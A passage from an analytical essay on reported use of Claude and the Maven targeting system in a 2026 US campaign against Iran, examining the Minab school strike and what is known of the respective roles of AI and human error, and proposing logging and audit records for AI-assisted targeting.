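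Two accounts give Claude a smaller role. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One calls it an add-on, partly because Maven could combine data and assess strike damage before language models arrived. It also cites the view of Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. Defense One's argument from Maven's earlier abilities is partly inference, since those functions may have used Claude by February. An interface can also influence decisions. If an officer asks for the most urgent missile sites near the coast and Claude turns the request into a database search, how it interprets "urgent" affects which sites the officer sees first.

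As the story spread, reports began to link the figure of 1,000 targets to Claude. The Post's article, reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reported that the military had used its most advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It cited three unnamed people for its description of Maven's role, which included suggesting hundreds of targets. OODA Loop, a news site, shortened this to say that Maven, integrated with Claude, had found and prioritised 1,000 targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* then said that Claude itself had suggested roughly 1,000. But the Post's figure of 1,000 was for targets struck, and software did not necessarily propose all of them.

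Many of the targets were also much older than the software. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing plans and target lists for a war with Iran. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. A model could have helped to rank sites already on file, but it did not discover them.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison covers the whole system, and the total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in position. How much a language model contributed is unknown. Its role could have been anything from speeding up file searches to strongly influencing the order of attack.

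Five people told the Post that Israel's military also used Maven, but only the US version is reported to include Claude. Accounts of Israeli targeting in this war are therefore not evidence that a language model was used.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the bombing, a US missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents arrived to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began. The Iranian outlet Etemad Online, quoted by the monitoring group Airwars, timed the first missile at 11:20 and a second shortly afterwards. Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting outside for his sons, aged seven and eight, who both died. He told the Post that he heard three or four large explosions and that the entrance had collapsed when he got up.

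Iranian officials gave a death toll of at least 175, most of them children, and state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults. A senators' letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) gives a lower figure for children, about 120 of at least 175 dead. The senators wrote that, if those numbers are right, it was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

The evidence of US responsibility is strong. Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame by July.

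The school building had once belonged to the base, which the Revolutionary Guards' navy used. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up to separate the two, the watchtowers disappeared and the school gained its own entrances. It later had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the preliminary findings said that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the main US target database, still listed the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command, and that officers there used the data to set the missile's coordinates. Other anonymous sources told the Post that the building was on file as a factory, or that the intended target was an arms depot nearby.

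An analyst had noticed the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, but recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.

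CNN's sources describe a later and more serious failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts about outdated intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed their account.

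A general from outside Central Command led the formal inquiry and submitted a report to the command in April, but the command did not release it. One US official told Cohen the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources said leaders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, though the official replied that the inquiry replaced it. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 24 July asking when the report would come out and why the school had stayed on the list.

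On 19 September PressTV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) that US officials had known within hours that their own forces were responsible for the strike. It attributed this to officials involved in the inquiry. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

### Whether an AI tool played a part

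No public evidence shows that an AI tool put the school on the target list. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. Officials have an interest in protecting software that the Pentagon is expanding, but their account fits the dates, since the building was already mislabelled as military in 2019, about five years before US defence agencies began using Claude.

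The dates do not rule out a later role for AI. Maven ranked targets for the campaign, so it may have given the school's entry a priority, and Claude may have summarised the file, but neither is known to have happened. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that analysts build target databases on Maven. The published accounts do not establish that Maven also displayed the alerts. If it did, commanders overrode a correct warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

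Others blame the pace that software makes possible. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting run ahead of human checking. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* summarises a similar analysis, which blames the strike on stale data and an accelerated process rather than a language model. The bypassed alerts fit this explanation, but commanders have skipped checks without such software. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

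Semafor argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. That is a fair argument for connecting targeting software to public sources, but a model given only the official entry would probably have repeated that the building was military. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise warn that outdated data can pass through decision-support systems directly into decisions about force.

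### Where someone could have caught the error

The analyst's 2019 note is the closest equivalent in Minab to the engineer's "probably" in the river example. The brigade in that invented example lost its warning because a language model shortened a sentence, but in Minab the warning stayed in a tool that was not connected to the target database.

| Point in the process | What someone could have noticed | Time available | What sources report |
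|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | Fence, new entrances, sports field | About ten years | One analyst noticed, but the entry stayed the same |
| Repeated reviews of the site | The same changes, and public listings | Years | Nobody corrected the entry |
| Vetting before the campaign | Imagery seven years old | Probably weeks | Central Command reviewed targets, but may not have used the optional vetting process |
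| Commanders' approval | Alerts about outdated intelligence | Unknown | Commanders bypassed them |
| Legal advice | Age of the evidence | Unknown | No public account |
| Final orders | A school in recent imagery | Unknown | No public account |

There was time to check this building, a fixed site that had been a school for years. But if an analyst needed one hour to compare a target with recent imagery, checking all 1,000 of the first day's targets would have taken 25 analysts a 40-hour week. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at combatant commands, according to The New York Times. Those analysts had other work, however, and the database held thousands of locations. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed them.

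Even a staff with too few analysts could have used the alerts to decide what to check first. Commanders could have started with old entries for buildings likely to contain people and, if they could not verify an entry, left it off the first day's list. Delay carries a military risk, since crews and equipment may leave a base once a war starts. But commanders have to weigh that risk for each target, and a general wish for speed does not justify skipping the check on all of them.

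Checking targets gets harder once a campaign is under way. The 13,000 targets struck by 9 April average about 320 a day. Spending an hour checking each one would take 40 analysts working eight hours every day. A mobile missile launcher may also move before the check is finished.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the duty under the law of war to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's account of the alerts is correct, it would strengthen that argument. A commander who relies on a wrong file may have made a reasonable mistake, but that is much harder to argue if the commander bypassed a warning that the file was old.

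### Why wartime evidence settles little

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, for the military as well as the public. According to CNN's sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used the information. Research by Just Security, a law and policy site, found that signals from senior leaders can shape both the scope and the outcome of a military investigation. The signals in this case were strong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's director had lost his job after an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

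The campaign also has no comparison case, because no second headquarters fought the same first day without Claude or without Maven. Cooper said that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds, but he did not specify a task or say how long officers spent checking the result. The mistakes that become public are not a fair sample, so one known error among 1,000 targets does not give an error rate. Minab drew attention because many children died and witnesses filmed the aftermath, whereas a missile that hit an empty shed by mistake might never be reported.

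The people who assign credit and blame also have interests in the matter. Anthropic's lawyers cited reports of Claude's use in Iran to challenge the government's measures against the company. Officials credit AI with the speed of the campaign but blame people for the strike on a school. Incident databases do not resolve the disagreement, because they rely on the same press reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states as fact that algorithmic recommendations contributed to the school strike. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* qualifies its account of the same event with "purportedly" and "reportedly", which is closer to the evidence.

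### Records that would help

Each location in the US target database has its own "basic encyclopedia" number. If Maven logged every request to a language model along with the numbers of the targets involved, an investigator could search for the school's number and find out in minutes whether Claude had handled its file. Finding no match would be good evidence that Claude had not, provided the logs were complete.

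A log for targeting would need to record the question, the answer, the sources and their dates, and any alerts on the screen. It should also record who dismissed an alert and the reason they gave. For Minab, such a log could show whether a summary left out the age of the imagery or whether an officer saw the date and went ahead. Text takes up little storage, so the main difficulties are protecting the log from an enemy and giving someone time to read it.

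Staff edits would show how people changed the model's output. If a summary contained "military, last confirmed 2013" and the final target file contained only "military", comparing the two would show that a person had removed the date. Edits also give a rough idea of how carefully officers review summaries. A staff that accepts 500 long summaries unchanged, after ten seconds each, has probably not checked them. A single unchanged summary is much weaker evidence, because the officer may have checked it and found it correct.

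Incident reports would record doubts that logs miss. The 2019 analyst wrote down a doubt, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns and how anyone reviews a target afterwards. The House proposal for reporting AI incidents would only partly help, because a wrong database entry is not obviously an AI incident. Investigators may not know whether AI was involved until they have read the logs, so a reporting system should accept any suspected targeting error.

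Auditors should read these records without waiting for a disaster. They could draw 200 targets at random from a campaign, note which ones a language model had helped to process, and check how many files in each group were out of date. The comparison would be imperfect, because staffs may use the model on harder or more urgent cases, but it would be better evidence than any published so far. An office outside the command that ordered the strikes should hold the logs, given how long Central Command has kept the Minab report. That office could publish the number of files checked, alerts overridden and errors found without naming any targets.
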